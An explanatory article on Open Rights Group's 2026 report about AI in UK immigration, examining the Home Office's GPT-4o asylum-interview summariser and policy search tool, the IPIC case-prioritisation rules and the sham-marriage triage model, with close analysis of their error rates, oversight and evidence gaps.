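# Open Rights Group's October 2026 report on AI in the UK immigration system and at its borders

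## What is the report, and what does it claim?

On 27 October 2026 the Open Rights Group (ORG), a digital rights organisation, published Fabio Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination: Unpacking the Digital Hostile Environment*. The 105-page report surveys the software that the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, increasingly uses to decide who may enter and stay in the country. Chiusi argues that artificial intelligence is already used in crucial parts of the immigration system and is on course to shape all of it, and that the public has very little means of finding out how.

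ORG is openly a campaigning body. According to Open Rights Group's *Who We Are*, it began in 2005, has more than 40,000 members and supporters, and lobbies and goes to court over privacy and free speech. One of its court cases concerned the "immigration exemption", a clause in data protection law that lets the Home Office set aside some of people's rights over their own data for immigration control. The report's web page also links to ORG's campaign "Ban AI in immigration decisions". This doesn't make the report wrong, but it is one side's case, argued from documents, rather than an audit.

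Chiusi was a technology reporter for a decade before he turned to research. AlgorithmWatch's *Fabio Chiusi (he/him)* lists him as a research associate at the organisation, a Berlin group that studies automated decision-making, and as project lead for its *Automating Society Report 2020*. For the ORG report, he used desk and literature research, interviews with experts, and Home Office documents released through freedom of information requests. These methods can show what officials have bought, announced or refused to disclose, but because none of them involves running the software, they provide much weaker evidence of how often a tool gets a case wrong.

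Two MPs wrote forewords to the report, and Open Rights Group's press release, *AI being embedded across immigration system in 'near total secrecy'*, quotes both. Bell Ribeiro-Addy, of the governing Labour Party, complains that the Home Office "has been reluctant to publish the documents" that would explain how it uses AI on asylum claims. Pete Wishart, of the Scottish National Party, doubts the government's emphasis on speed, saying that "a quicker wrong decision is not an improvement." He also objects that claimants do not learn when AI has played a part in their case, so they cannot challenge its output.

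### The hostile environment

The subtitle refers to the hostile environment, which Theresa May introduced in 2012 as Home Secretary. Elton (2026), in *AI is creating a 'digital hostile environment', report warns*, describes it as a set of policies meant to make life difficult for people living in the UK without legal immigration status. Its best-known symbol was a fleet of vans carrying the message "go home". Its more lasting part was the Immigration Acts of 2014 and 2016, which obliged landlords and banks to check people's status and toughened the penalties for illegal working.

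Some of those checks have since become digital, and employers look up a worker's right to work through an online service. Vink (2025), in *Discriminatory automated digital identity status check services*, describes how flawed data or a technical glitch can make the service wrongly show that someone has no right to work, and reports that some migrants have ended up destitute as a result.

Chiusi extends the term "Hostile Environment" when he writes of an "automated Hostile Environment". The original policy made employers and landlords check people's immigration status, whereas the systems in his report are mostly used by officials. He argues that they share an aim: governments treat migration as a permanent emergency and migrants as suspects, and then look for algorithms to manage both. He calls the underlying belief "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating social questions as technical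 problems with technical solutions.

### How an asylum claim proceeds

Several of the tools relate to asylum, a state's protection for people facing persecution in their own country. A person can claim asylum on arrival, at an intake unit in Croydon, south London, or from detention, according to Lenegan's (2026) *Short overview of the asylum procedure*. Screening usually comes first. An immigration officer photographs and fingerprints the claimant and asks who they are, where they come from and why they want asylum, according to the government guidance *Claim asylum in the UK*.

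The Home Office then chooses a route for the claim. If the claimant could be removed to a safe third country, a special unit may refuse to consider the claim. Unaccompanied children go to specially trained decision-makers, and most other claimants enter the regular procedure. Much therefore depends on an official's view of a young person's age when that person has no papers, and software that estimates age would matter at this stage.

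In the regular procedure, the claimant has a main interview with a caseworker, the official who handles the claim, and explains how they suffered persecution and why they fear going back. Most of these interviews take place by video call. The caseworker takes notes in an "interview record", and the claimant receives a copy of the record and the audio recording. *Claim asylum in the UK* warns that anything the claimant leaves out can count against them. A caseworker then weighs the account against what the Home Office knows about the country and writes a decision. The two language-model tools in the report are used between the interview and the decision.

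Lenegan notes that no time limit applies to this first decision. People who claimed on or after 2 March 2026 receive 30 months' permission to stay if they succeed, while successful earlier claimants received five years. A person whose claim fails has 14 days to appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent judicial body, and normally cannot be removed while the appeal is pending. Further appeals can concern only points of law.

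The Home Office's *Immigration and Asylum Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe a bill that would create an Independent Immigration Appeals Authority to hear appeals, with a further right of appeal to the Upper Tribunal. The bill passed from the House of Commons to the Lords on 18 November 2026 and is not yet law. Despite its name, the authority would sit within the Home Office, as the International Bar Association's *Immigration* points out. Who hears appeals matters because an appeal is the main chance to correct the error when a machine-written summary distorts someone's account and the caseworker misses it.

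### The systems

The report covers software at very different stages of development, but Open Rights Group's wording blurs the differences. The summary on its website describes the asylum and casework tools as "trialled or used" without distinguishing between the two, and its press release puts everything under a heading about what AI is "currently" doing. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a separate Open Rights Group briefing, does give a date for the full rollout of the two language-model tools, and the Electronic Immigration Network's *Report warns use of AI in immigration system* describes the facial recognition at the Port of Holyhead in Wales as a trial.

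| System | Purpose | Trial or use |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) | Summarises transcripts of asylum interviews | In use by all asylum caseworkers since April 2026 |
| Asylum Policy Search (APS) | Answers caseworkers' questions from country policy documents | In use by all asylum decision-makers since July 2025 |
| Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) | Recommends which cases officials should act on | "Trialled or used" |
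| Marriage triage tool | Gives couples a red or green light according to the suspected risk of a sham marriage | "Trialled or used" |
| Facial age estimation | Estimates an asylum seeker's age from a photograph | "Trialled or used" |
| Phone searches | Sift the phones of people who entered irregularly for evidence of immigration offences | "Trialled or used" |
| Live facial recognition | Compares passing faces with a watchlist, at Holyhead to find people under deportation orders | On trial at Holyhead |
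| Drones, satellites and surveillance towers | Watch the border, above all for small boats | In use, according to ORG; the report speaks of towers "deployed in the Channel" |
| Cerberus | Combines border data to pick out people and goods for checks | In use, according to ORG, which gives no stage |

### Three kinds of software

"AI" refers to a wide range of systems in that table, and their differences affect how each can fail and how an outsider could check it.

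In a rules-based system, people write the conditions and the computer applies them. For example, the Home Office may invite claimants from a fixed list of countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan, to a single interview that combines screening with the main interview. A program that flagged every claimant from a listed country would be rules-based. It might still treat people unfairly, but anyone who could read the rules could see how.

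Developers train a machine-learning model by giving a computer many examples with known answers, rather than by writing the model's rules by hand. The computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs come close to those answers. For facial age estimation, the examples are photographs of people whose ages the developers know, and the finished model estimates ages from new photographs. Reading the model's code reveals little, so an outsider has to test it on people of known age to see whether it is less accurate for some groups than for others. This can easily happen if the training photographs included few people from those groups.

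A generative language model is also a trained model, but it produces new text, piece by piece, from patterns in an enormous body of writing. ACS, the immigration example, writes a summary of an interview rather than copying out the important passages. The summary may drop a fact, change its meaning or add something the claimant never said, and somebody has to compare it with the transcript to check it.

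Chiusi cannot tell which of these descriptions fits Cerberus. In a passage that the Electronic Immigration Network quotes, he asks how the public can know whether the system's risk assessments amount to automated racial profiling if outsiders cannot even find out which type of software produces them.

### What the report claims

The report's first claim is that AI is spreading across the whole immigration system. The table shows AI tools in many parts of the system, but it is weaker evidence of how widely each tool is used, because a trial at one port and a tool on every caseworker's screen each count as one entry.

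The second claim, which ORG emphasises most in its publicity, is that the systems "operate in near-total secrecy". Chiusi writes that officials routinely cite national security to refuse information requests or redact what they release, and that in at least one instance the authorities pressed a researcher to withdraw published findings. Under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, anyone may ask a public body for information it holds (an FOI request). The body must normally reply within 20 working days and may withhold material only under exemptions listed in the Act, which include national security.

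Campaigners usually ask for an impact assessment, a document in which a public body works out how a system will affect people's data or their equal treatment. Data protection law requires one when a use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk, but it does not oblige the body to publish it. The government also keeps a public algorithm register, where departments describe their tools on a common form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. People should be able to find this information without asking for it, but Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, found neither ACS nor APS on the register in October 2026.

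"Near-total" describes some systems better than others. The Home Office published an evaluation of its ACS pilot in April 2025, including the error rate, but Chiusi could establish much less about Cerberus.

Third, the report claims that the systems encode discrimination. Chiusi argues that these technologies have a record of bias, that models trained on data full of hostile narratives about migration will reproduce that hostility, and that the people subjected to them have the least power to object. Claudia Aradau, a professor of international politics at King's College London whom ORG quotes in support, goes further and calls hostility "both an intended and unintended consequence" of such systems. The argument about training data applies only to trained models, so the report would need a separate argument to show that hand-written rules discriminate. The secrecy it alleges also makes discrimination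 harder to show, because if the Home Office withholds a system's results, critics have to rely on what similar technology has done elsewhere. For Cerberus, at least, the report raises racial profiling as a question rather than a finding.

The fourth claim is that much of the technology comes from American, Israeli and other foreign defence and security companies, which leaves Britain dependent on them and poorly placed to become the "AI maker" that ministers want it to be. The surveillance towers, for instance, come from Anduril, an American defence firm. The press release uses "most" where the report's summary has "much".

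Finally, Chiusi describes a "regulatory vacuum" that ministers have no intention of filling, and Open Rights Group (ORG) goes as far as to say in its press release, "There is no regulation." That is too strong. ORG's own briefing on the asylum tools cites a legal opinion it commissioned, which warns of possible breaches of data protection law and of the Public Sector Equality Duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect different groups. Those laws bind the Home Office whatever software it uses. The defensible claim is that Britain has no general statute written for AI. The report's five recommendations follow from these complaints and include stronger freedom of information law and strict regulation of high-risk systems.

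### The ChatGPT briefing

That briefing is easily confused with the report. ORG published it on 12 October 2026, two weeks before the report, held an event for MPs on AI in immigration the next day, and used the same header image for both publications. But the briefing is only 20 pages long and covers only ACS and APS. It came out of a six-month investigation in which Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, a Green MP, sent questions and letters to ministers. Its sources are the ministers' answers, two ministerial letters and six FOI responses. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* shows that the figures in circulation for how many AI summaries failed the Home Office's own checks come from the briefing. The demand that the Home Office suspend both tools also comes from the briefing.

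According to ORG, both tools run on GPT-4o, a model from the company behind ChatGPT, and the Home Office accesses the model through a Microsoft service for businesses. Despite the briefing's title, caseworkers are not typing claimants' stories into the public ChatGPT website. Illingworth adds that no published government document names the model. A third ORG text, *Automating the hostile environment* (14 January 2026), has a title similar to the report's and also deals with AI in asylum decisions.

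## How are language models used in asylum decisions?

Two of the AI tools that Chiusi documents give machine-written text to the official who decides an asylum claim. ACS summarises interviews, and APS answers questions about country policy. More is public about these two tools than about most of the software in his report, but the detail comes largely from outside it, in the Home Office's evaluation of its pilots, ministers' answers to MPs, and the disclosures behind the ChatGPT briefing.

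### From interview to summary

ACS sends a large language model the transcript of the main interview, along with written instructions called a prompt. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The model writes a short summary, which the caseworker reads to get to know the case or to refresh their memory after a gap. The Home Office expects the caseworker to read the transcript as well.

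According to Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment*, the Home Office uses GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, and a company called Methods Analytics helped develop both tools. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the error rates for ACS are a poor guide to how a current model would handle the same transcripts.

A summary also repeats any flaws in the transcript, and it can't include facts the interviewer never asked about. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration examined asylum casework in 2025. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) describes caseworkers who asked claimants to limit their answers and who failed to explore important facts. About four in five of the caseworkers who gave a view thought the two-hour target was too short for a thorough interview. The Home Office replied that it had allowed at least two and a half hours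 since November 2024. By the department's own scoring system, 64% of interviews were satisfactory in the year to October 2025.

It is not entirely clear when ACS went live. In *Asylum*, a written answer on 20 April, Norris (2026), the asylum minister at the time, listed ACS as one of two tools "in use" but wrote a few paragraphs later that the Home Office had not yet rolled it out. He answered two more questions on 28 April, writing in one answer that ACS had become operational the day before and in the other that it was not yet operational. ORG dates the rollout to April 2026, and the last days of that month seem most likely.

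### Searching country policy

APS works more like a chatbot. A caseworker types a question, and the tool searches Country Policy and Information Notes, in which the Home Office describes conditions in a country and how to approach common kinds of claim, and Country of Origin Information Requests, which deal with one-off queries. The model then writes an answer with references, and the caseworker is supposed to open the full document before relying on it. Caseworkers use APS to prepare for the interview and again when they write the decision.

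A caseworker might ask APS whether the police in a particular country protect people from gangs. If, according to the policy note, they generally do except in one province, an answer that omits the exception would still read well but would be wrong for a claimant from that province. The notes already summarise reports from other bodies, so a caseworker who reads only the APS answer is relying on a summary of a summary.

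The Home Office tried APS in two units between October and December 2024, with 50 caseworkers using it and 30 working without it. Those using it logged 37 fewer minutes of country research per case, 12 before the interview and 25 at the decision stage. They judged the answer sufficient for 82% of their queries. Of the 39 who replied to a survey afterwards, 79% were confident that the answers matched the policy notes, but only 54% wanted to keep using the tool.

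APS had reached every decision-making unit by July 2025, but caseworkers outside the pilot were less positive about it. Tuckett writes that its effectiveness and reliability "were varied". In his survey that summer, 95 of 252 caseworkers had used APS and 142 had used no AI tool. Leaving out those who ticked "not applicable", 52% agreed that the AI tools they had used were accurate and relevant, and 15% disagreed. 40% thought the tools had made them more productive, and 28% thought they had not. The answers aren't only about APS, because 38 people had used other AI tools.

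The Home Office does not permit staff to use Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, in asylum interviews or decisions, but inspectors found evidence that staff had used both Copilot and ChatGPT in interviews and decision letters. The official tools do not involve the public ChatGPT website, so at least some caseworkers used it on their own initiative. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these incidents.

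Nobody seems to be measuring how often APS is wrong in daily use. In April 2026 Norris wrote that specialists and the Home Office's country policy team were still testing it. The Electronic Immigration Network reported that by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing was over. However, caseworkers can trace an APS reference back to its source, which they couldn't do in the pilot version of ACS.

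### Why an omission is hard to notice

The model writes a summary step by step, each time picking a likely continuation of the prompt, the transcript and its own text so far. It does not go through the transcript and check off each fact. To turn 50 pages into a short document, it has to leave out nearly everything, and what it keeps depends on patterns it learned from other texts.

Asylum claims are hard for a language model to summarise because a claim can depend on a detail that would be trivial in most documents, such as the date of an arrest, the name of a local militia, or a correction on page 40 to an answer on page 6. The model may leave out such a detail, or add something the claimant never said. If a claimant says that "men" came to the house and later talks about the police, the model may write that the police came to the house because that is the likeliest sentence.

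Invented details are easier to catch than omissions because they appear in the summary, where a caseworker who remembers the interview or checks the transcript can object to them. A summary that leaves out a detail can still read fluently and be true in every sentence. Illingworth points out that you can only see an omission if you already know what should be there. The claimant knows, but the Home Office does not show claimants the summary.

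An omission from a summary could also make an applicant seem inconsistent. If a woman describes two arrests and the summary mentions only one, her caseworker could find the second in a witness statement and suspect that she has changed her story. The transcript would clear this up, if the caseworker thinks to check it.

References to the transcript would let a caseworker check each statement in the summary, but would not help find passages the model had skipped. The designers left references out of the pilot version of ACS to keep the software simple, and the Home Office noted that it could revisit the decision later. Some caseworkers in the pilot complained that without references the tool saved them little time.

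### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tested ACS in two decision-making units for eight weeks in May and June 2024 and for another eight in September and October. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers received summaries and 15 did not; in the second, 45 did and 15 did not. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. The Home Office chose the units because they were available, and did not explain in its evaluation how it divided staff between the groups. If faster or more motivated caseworkers were given the tool, some of the time saved was due to those differences between staff rather than to the tool.

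In the pilot, technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it, and withdrew the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or missing information. The full rollout has no such check, so faulty summaries can now reach caseworkers. Foxglove, a group that campaigns for fair technology in public services, cited the 9% figure when it demanded a halt to the rollout. Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* quotes Foxglove's head of strategy calling ACS a "dodgy bot".

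Caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript, which implies that a review took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The caseworkers logged the times themselves.

The user surveys were too small to show how thousands of caseworkers feel about the summaries, though the answers are useful feedback for a designer. ORG and ministers both repeat that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. The first-phase survey had 26 replies, and the Home Office discarded the second because only six people answered. The 23% appears to come from the first survey, in which case it would represent six people. By the same calculation, 20 people found that the summary helped them understand a case quickly, 17 wanted to keep using it, and only 11 thought it contained the right amount of information.

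The Home Office also concluded that ACS had no effect on the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample from each group and found that a similar proportion were acceptable. The evaluation does not give the sample sizes, and small samples could easily miss a real difference. The reviewers used Calibre, the Home Office's system for scoring casework, which has problems of its own. From Calibre data for the year to October 2025, Tuckett calculated that 54% of asylum decisions were satisfactory. The Home Office got 62% for the same period, and nobody could reconcile the two figures.

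The most important thing missing from the pilot is a human baseline. A tired official reading a 50-page transcript also misses things, but the Home Office never measured how often, so the 9% figure could be better or worse than the old way of working.

### The checks after rollout

Home Office specialists have continued to check ACS summaries since the rollout, but only a sample. Between April and July 2026 they checked 203 summaries, of which 139 passed and 45 failed, according to figures Illingworth cites from the department's response to an FOI request.

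That makes 184, and neither Illingworth nor the Electronic Immigration Network explains what happened to the other 19. Some may have gone to a second review, which covers any summary that fails or that a checker flags. Specialists reviewed 56 summaries a second time. If these included all 45 failures, the other 11 may well have come from the missing 19, which would leave eight unaccounted for. Counting all 19 as failures would raise the failure rate from 22% to 32%.

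At the second review, 30 of the 56 failed, which Illingworth stresses is more than half. Up to 26 summaries that had failed or raised a doubt the first time did not fail the second time, so either the checkers disagree fairly often or the first review is deliberately strict. ORG divides the 30 by the original 203 and gets 15%, which is the figure to use if the second review is the better judgement. Otherwise, the figure is 22%.

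The count also depends partly on chance, since another 203 summaries would have produced a somewhat different one. The standard calculation gives a 95% range of about 17% to 28% for 45 failures in 203, and about 11% to 20% for 30 failures. Both ranges assume that the specialists chose summaries at random, and the Home Office has not shown that they did. The true rate is lower if they chose difficult cases, and higher if they chose summaries that were short and easy to check.

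Open Rights Group also emphasises its estimate that the specialists checked 0.3% of summaries. The Home Office handles an average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 over four months, and the 203 summaries checked are 0.3% of that. The estimate is rough. If ACS only went live on 27 April, the period is nearer three months and the share nearer 0.4%. The estimate also assumes one summary per case. The whole queue of undecided claims had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025, so 70,000 cases in four months may include many in which nobody summarised a new interview. If so, the specialists checked a larger share than ORG estimates.

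The small share of summaries that specialists check hardly affects the estimate of the error rate, because a random sample of 203 is about as informative about 70,000 summaries as about 20,000. But it does limit how many individual mistakes they can catch. At ORG's rates, about 220 of every 1,000 summaries would fail a check, and the specialists would look at three of the 1,000.

Caseworkers can report bad summaries to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth thinks this number reflects the limits of the inbox rather than the quality of the summaries. He is probably right, since people rarely use voluntary reporting channels and caseworkers can't report omissions they haven't noticed.

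ORG calls the new failure rates "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9%. They are higher, but the checkers were applying a different test.

| | Pilot, 2024 | After rollout, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate, or information missing | Not useful for orientation, or a consistency score of 2 or below |
| Failed | 9% | 22% at first review; 15% of the sample at second review |
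| What followed | Specialists withdrew the summary | The summary went to a second review |

A summary can fail on only two of the current form's five criteria. One is whether it is "useful as a case-orientation aid", meaning whether it helps a caseworker understand what the case is about, and the other is consistency, meaning whether it agrees with the facts in the transcript. The specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts of the interview, but a low relevance score does not make the summary fail.

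In the example of the woman arrested twice, the summary describes her first arrest correctly but omits the second, during which she was tortured. It is consistent because everything in it agrees with the transcript. A checker may well find it useful for orientation, since it explains who she is and roughly what she fears. It would then pass despite scoring badly on relevance. Another checker might fail it as useless because it omits the torture, but the criteria don't require this.

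In the pilot, missing information was a reason to withdraw a summary. The current test is therefore more lenient about omissions, but its usefulness criterion may make it stricter in other ways. Nobody outside the Home Office can tell whether it is stricter overall, so the rise from 9% to 22% doesn't prove that ACS got worse after the pilot. The rise does count against assuming that the Home Office followed its own analysts' recommendation to fix the problem before the rollout.

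### Rebuilding the prompt

The Home Office refuses to publish the ACS prompt, so Illingworth rebuilt one, sat the interview himself and ran the prompt a hundred times to see how the output varied.

The design has two strengths. First, Illingworth was the interviewee, so he knows what the summary should contain and can check it, as a claimant could if allowed to see it. Second, repeating the test can reveal omissions that don't appear in every summary. Language models usually choose among likely words with some randomness, so the same transcript can produce different summaries. If a model drops a fact in one run out of 20, someone who reads only one summary will probably never find out. Over 100 runs, the omission has a more than 99% chance of appearing at least once.

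The variation between his runs is evidence that chance can affect which version of a claimant's story the caseworker reads, but it doesn't give an error rate for ACS. His prompt is a reconstruction, and one extra line in the real prompt, such as an instruction to list every arrest, could change what the model keeps. The Home Office may also use settings that reduce the randomness. Even a hundred summaries cover only one interview, with a British academic who was not describing persecution through an interpreter. The Home Office could run the same experiment on its own tool with real transcripts.

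### Who decides, and where the minutes come from

The Home Office responds to these concerns by saying that ACS makes no decisions. Norris describes it as an aid built on the principle of a "human in the loop", and writes that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. If they do, a bad summary does little harm, because they will find its errors when they read the transcript. None of the 11 caseworkers whom the Home Office interviewed after the pilot felt that the summary had influenced a decision. This is some evidence that it had not, although people are not good judges of what has influenced them.

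Open Rights Group's June 2026 briefing, *AI in Asylum Decisions*, argues that human oversight should not reassure people, because the tools shape what an official sees before deciding and the official's sign-off does not undo this. It adds that caseworkers have no duty to check the AI's text against the source. This doesn't contradict the minister, because a caseworker can read both the summary and the transcript without comparing them.

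It is harder to establish whether caseworkers actually read the full transcript. An answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* cites the 23 minutes saved per case but also states that the tools "do not, and cannot, replace any part of the decision-making process". Illingworth argues that these claims contradict each other. The pilot measured time spent reviewing transcripts, so he concludes that caseworkers save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript.

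He is right about where the minutes come from, but his conclusion is a little hasty. Reviewing a transcript can include reading it once, rereading it weeks later and searching it for a half-remembered answer. A summary could shorten the rereading and searching without shortening the first reading. Caseworkers in the pilot did describe it as a refresher. Many of them will also have heard the claimant in person, since 73% of the caseworkers in Tuckett's survey always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer also makes the decision. And 49 minutes is long enough to read many transcripts in full.

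Time would be much tighter with a 50-page transcript, which would leave under a minute a page and no time to check the summary. Not every caseworker can rely on memory, either. Between April 2024 and May 2025, caseworkers left at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job, so some files must pass to people who never met the claimant. The two claims could both be true, but the pilot data aren't enough to confirm this because the Home Office recorded how long people took and not how much they read.

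The Home Office's quality reviewers routinely check whether caseworkers considered all the documents in a claim, and the department aims to sample 2% of decisions. Reviewers can see whether a decision deals with a piece of evidence, but it is much harder to tell whether the caseworker read the original document or relied on the AI summary. They don't review the summary itself.

Caseworkers have reasons to rely on AI summaries to save time. In the inspector's survey, 84% believed that senior managers put quantity ahead of quality, and the Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025. Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* argues that time targets and AI summaries are a bad combination. It also argues that writing a summary helps officials work out what they think, and that officials who receive one ready-made skip that step. This is plausible,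 and it would apply even to a summary with no mistakes. However, ORG has no measurements to support it, and the pilot's small check on decision quality found no such effect.

The overall figures do not show the saving so far. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, ORG calculated that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial asylum decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29%. ACS probably didn't cause this, since the queue was much shorter by then, and staffing and priorities change from year to year. Still, a longer wait weakens the best defence of the 23-minute saving, because a caseworker who interviewed someone months ago will remember less of what the summary leaves out.

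The Home Office is also developing an assistant to help caseworkers write asylum letters, according to the answer on Parallel Parliament. Unlike ACS and APS, which supply text for officials, this tool would help write text that claimants receive.

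## How does software pick out immigration cases and suspect marriages?

ACS and APS help officials with claims they are already handling. Two older Home Office tools are used earlier, to help choose which files or weddings officials examine. IPIC recommends immigration cases for action, and the marriage triage tool rates couples red or green. The two can go wrong in different ways because, according to the Home Office, its staff wrote the rules IPIC follows, whereas the department used machine learning to build the marriage tool.

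### How IPIC chooses a case

Much of what the public knows about IPIC comes from Privacy International, a group that campaigns against surveillance. It spent a year sending FOI requests and then complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) before the Home Office released some of the tool's training materials. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2024) also quotes at length from the Home Office's description of the tool.

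IPIC belongs to Immigration Enforcement, the part of the Home Office that detains and removes people. It is meant to save staff from "searching for the next suitable action or record to consider". Eastern Eye (2024) reports that the tool has run since 2019–2020, that it covers children as well as adults, and that officials were using it on removal cases in a caseload of about 41,000 asylum seekers. That figure doesn't show how many recommendations IPIC makes or how many of them officials accept.

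IPIC uses "business rules", each of which is a set of conditions that include or exclude records and leads to a suggested immigration action for an official to consider next. IPIC applies the rule to the widest possible pool of records. Managers can then narrow the results to suit their priorities, and staff see the remaining cases in ranked order. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* (2025), there are ten filters, including location and nationality.

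Privacy International says the records include each person's name, gender, nationality and date of birth, as well as details of detention, health, vulnerabilities, ethnic origin, biometric data and criminal convictions. "Associations data" links a person to others who have had dealings with the criminal justice system. IPIC can also draw on data from the GPS tags that some people wear as a condition of immigration bail.

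The records the software uses can be wrong. In its first analysis of the documents, in October 2024, Privacy International pointed to thousands of cases in which Home Office records had shown people with the wrong name, photograph or immigration status. Even a rule that works perfectly will pick out the wrong person if their record wrongly shows that they have no right to be in the country.

It is less clear what IPIC recommends. Privacy International writes that IPIC's recommendations inform decisions on detention, removal, voluntary departure, denial of services and referrals to other government departments. The training materials also mention bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, which lets EU citizens who lived in Britain before Brexit stay. The Home Office told the ICO that it does not use IPIC for decisions on applications to enter or remain, removal directions, or bail and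 its conditions.

The Home Office's and Chiusi's accounts of IPIC differ less than they seem to. The Home Office argues that IPIC only recommends which case a caseworker should take up next, never whether to grant or refuse anything, and the ICO accepted this. On this account, a tool could bring someone's bail conditions up for review without suggesting new ones. But the Home Office also told the ICO that accepting a recommendation means "the immigration action is appropriate", which is a judgement about the action as well as the order of cases. That gives some support to Chiusi's description of IPIC as a tool for assessing cases as well as prioritising them.

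### Accepting and rejecting

An official who receives a recommendation can accept or reject it. If it is accepted, a member of staff still has to enter the action in the main casework system before anything happens. The Home Office sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and says it encourages staff to reject those they think are wrong.

Officials must give a reason when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" towards acceptance. The Home Office may require reasons for rejections because they would help it find faulty rules, but it could remove that imbalance by asking for a brief explanation in both cases.

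In an invented case, Samuel's asylum claim has failed and he has no appeal left. Suppose one rule selects people with a refused claim, no pending appeal and a passport on file, and flags them for an official to consider for removal. The Home Office does not publish the real rules, so this one is a guess. A manager planning work in Leeds filters the results by location, and Samuel comes fourth on the list. A week earlier his solicitor sent in new medical evidence, but nobody has added it to his record.

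An official who looks beyond the record will find the letter, reject the recommendation and type a reason. Another official may check only whether Samuel meets the three conditions, see that he does, accept the recommendation and move on to the fifth name. Entering the action in the main system gives a second chance to notice the letter, but a small one if the same official does it a minute later from the same record.

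People's judgement shapes Samuel's case before either official sees it, since somebody decided that those three conditions were enough and a manager chose Leeds. He can't question these choices because, according to Privacy International, the Home Office tells people nothing about IPIC's part in their case. The Home Office checks the rules once a year against a random sample of data. The check might reveal a badly written rule, but it would come too late for Samuel, and it would miss his letter if it uses the same incomplete records.

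### Does it matter whether IPIC is AI?

Privacy International calls IPIC an "AI tool", and ORG includes it in a report on AI. The Home Office describes it as a set of business rules and stresses that it is "not trained". If that is right, IPIC is rules-based software, not machine learning. Some people would still call it AI, as computer scientists in the 1980s did with "expert systems" that applied hand-written rules. The disagreement is mostly about how broadly to define AI, and neither side is misdescribing the software.

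The distinction matters in one respect, because Chiusi's argument about hostile training data doesn't apply to a tool that wasn't trained. IPIC could still be unfair because of a badly chosen rule or filter, or records that reflect years of uneven policing.

The main benefit of a rules-based tool for someone in Samuel's position should be that the Home Office can tell him exactly which conditions put him on the list. But the Home Office keeps the rules secret because, it says, people would use them to avoid enforcement. This worry is more reasonable for written rules than for a trained model, because anyone can understand written rules. As long as they stay secret, though, Samuel is no better off than he would be with a model nobody could explain, and a wrong recommendation could lead to the same enforcement visit.

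### From the register office to a red light

A sham marriage is one that a couple enter to gain immigration status, without a genuine relationship. Couples who want to marry normally give notice to a registrar first. The Immigration Act 2014 created a scheme under which the registrar passes the notice to the Home Office if either partner is a foreign national without settled status or another exemption. The same applies to civil partnerships.

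The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2021) found that the Home Office introduced an automated system for these referrals in March 2015, as part of the hostile environment, and brought in the current triage version in April 2019. The developers used machine learning to train the tool on referrals from an unspecified three-year period. The tool therefore looks for couples who resemble those in past referrals, and any bias in how officials treated those couples is likely to carry over.

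How much bias carries over depends on what counted as a "sham" in the training data, which the Home Office has not explained. The model learned something about sham marriages if the developers used couples whose relationships were found to be false after a thorough investigation. But if they used couples whom officials had decided to investigate, it learned whom officials tend to suspect. Either model would give couples a red or green light, so an outsider would need the data to tell which one was in use.

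Public Law Project's *Sham marriages and algorithmic decision-making in the Home Office* revealed the tool in February 2021. The legal charity, which challenges government decisions, obtained documents that explain the ratings. A red rating calls for an investigation "to rule out or identify sham activity", according to text reprinted by the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures. A green rating means that no investigation is warranted.

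The model uses eight criteria, according to a 2021 press report in the same AI Incident Database, and the Home Office refused to release them. In its equality assessment, the department warned of possible indirect discrimination by age, which suggests that the result depends on the partners' ages or something closely connected with age. Red ratings are much more common for some nationalities than for others, though this doesn't prove that nationality is one of the criteria.

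The only figure for volume, from the same press report, is that between 20% and 25% of the couples in the scheme received a red light. That figure alone is little help in judging how well the tool works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 couples give notice, 50 of the relationships are shams, and the tool gives a red light to 225 couples, including 40 of the shams. It would catch 80% of the shams, but 185 of the 225 couples under suspicion would be genuine. Anyone could do this calculation for the actual tool if they had the real figures. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice, at New York University, concluded that little is known about how well the system detects sham marriages.

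### What a couple then faces

The Home Office writes to the couple within 28 days of their notice to say whether it will investigate. The Upper Tribunal described these letters in a case about what the Home Office had to disclose. In them, the Home Office asks the couple to confirm their contact details and comply with the investigation, and warns that they are unlikely to get permission to marry if they fail to comply without a reasonable excuse. An investigation can extend the wait before the wedding from 28 days to 70.

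Paperwork can stop a couple's wedding even if nobody has shown that their relationship is false. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice describes one couple whom the Home Office reportedly ruled non-compliant because they did not supply six months of bank statements, although their account had been open for only four. Couples ruled non-compliant have to give notice again and restart the process.

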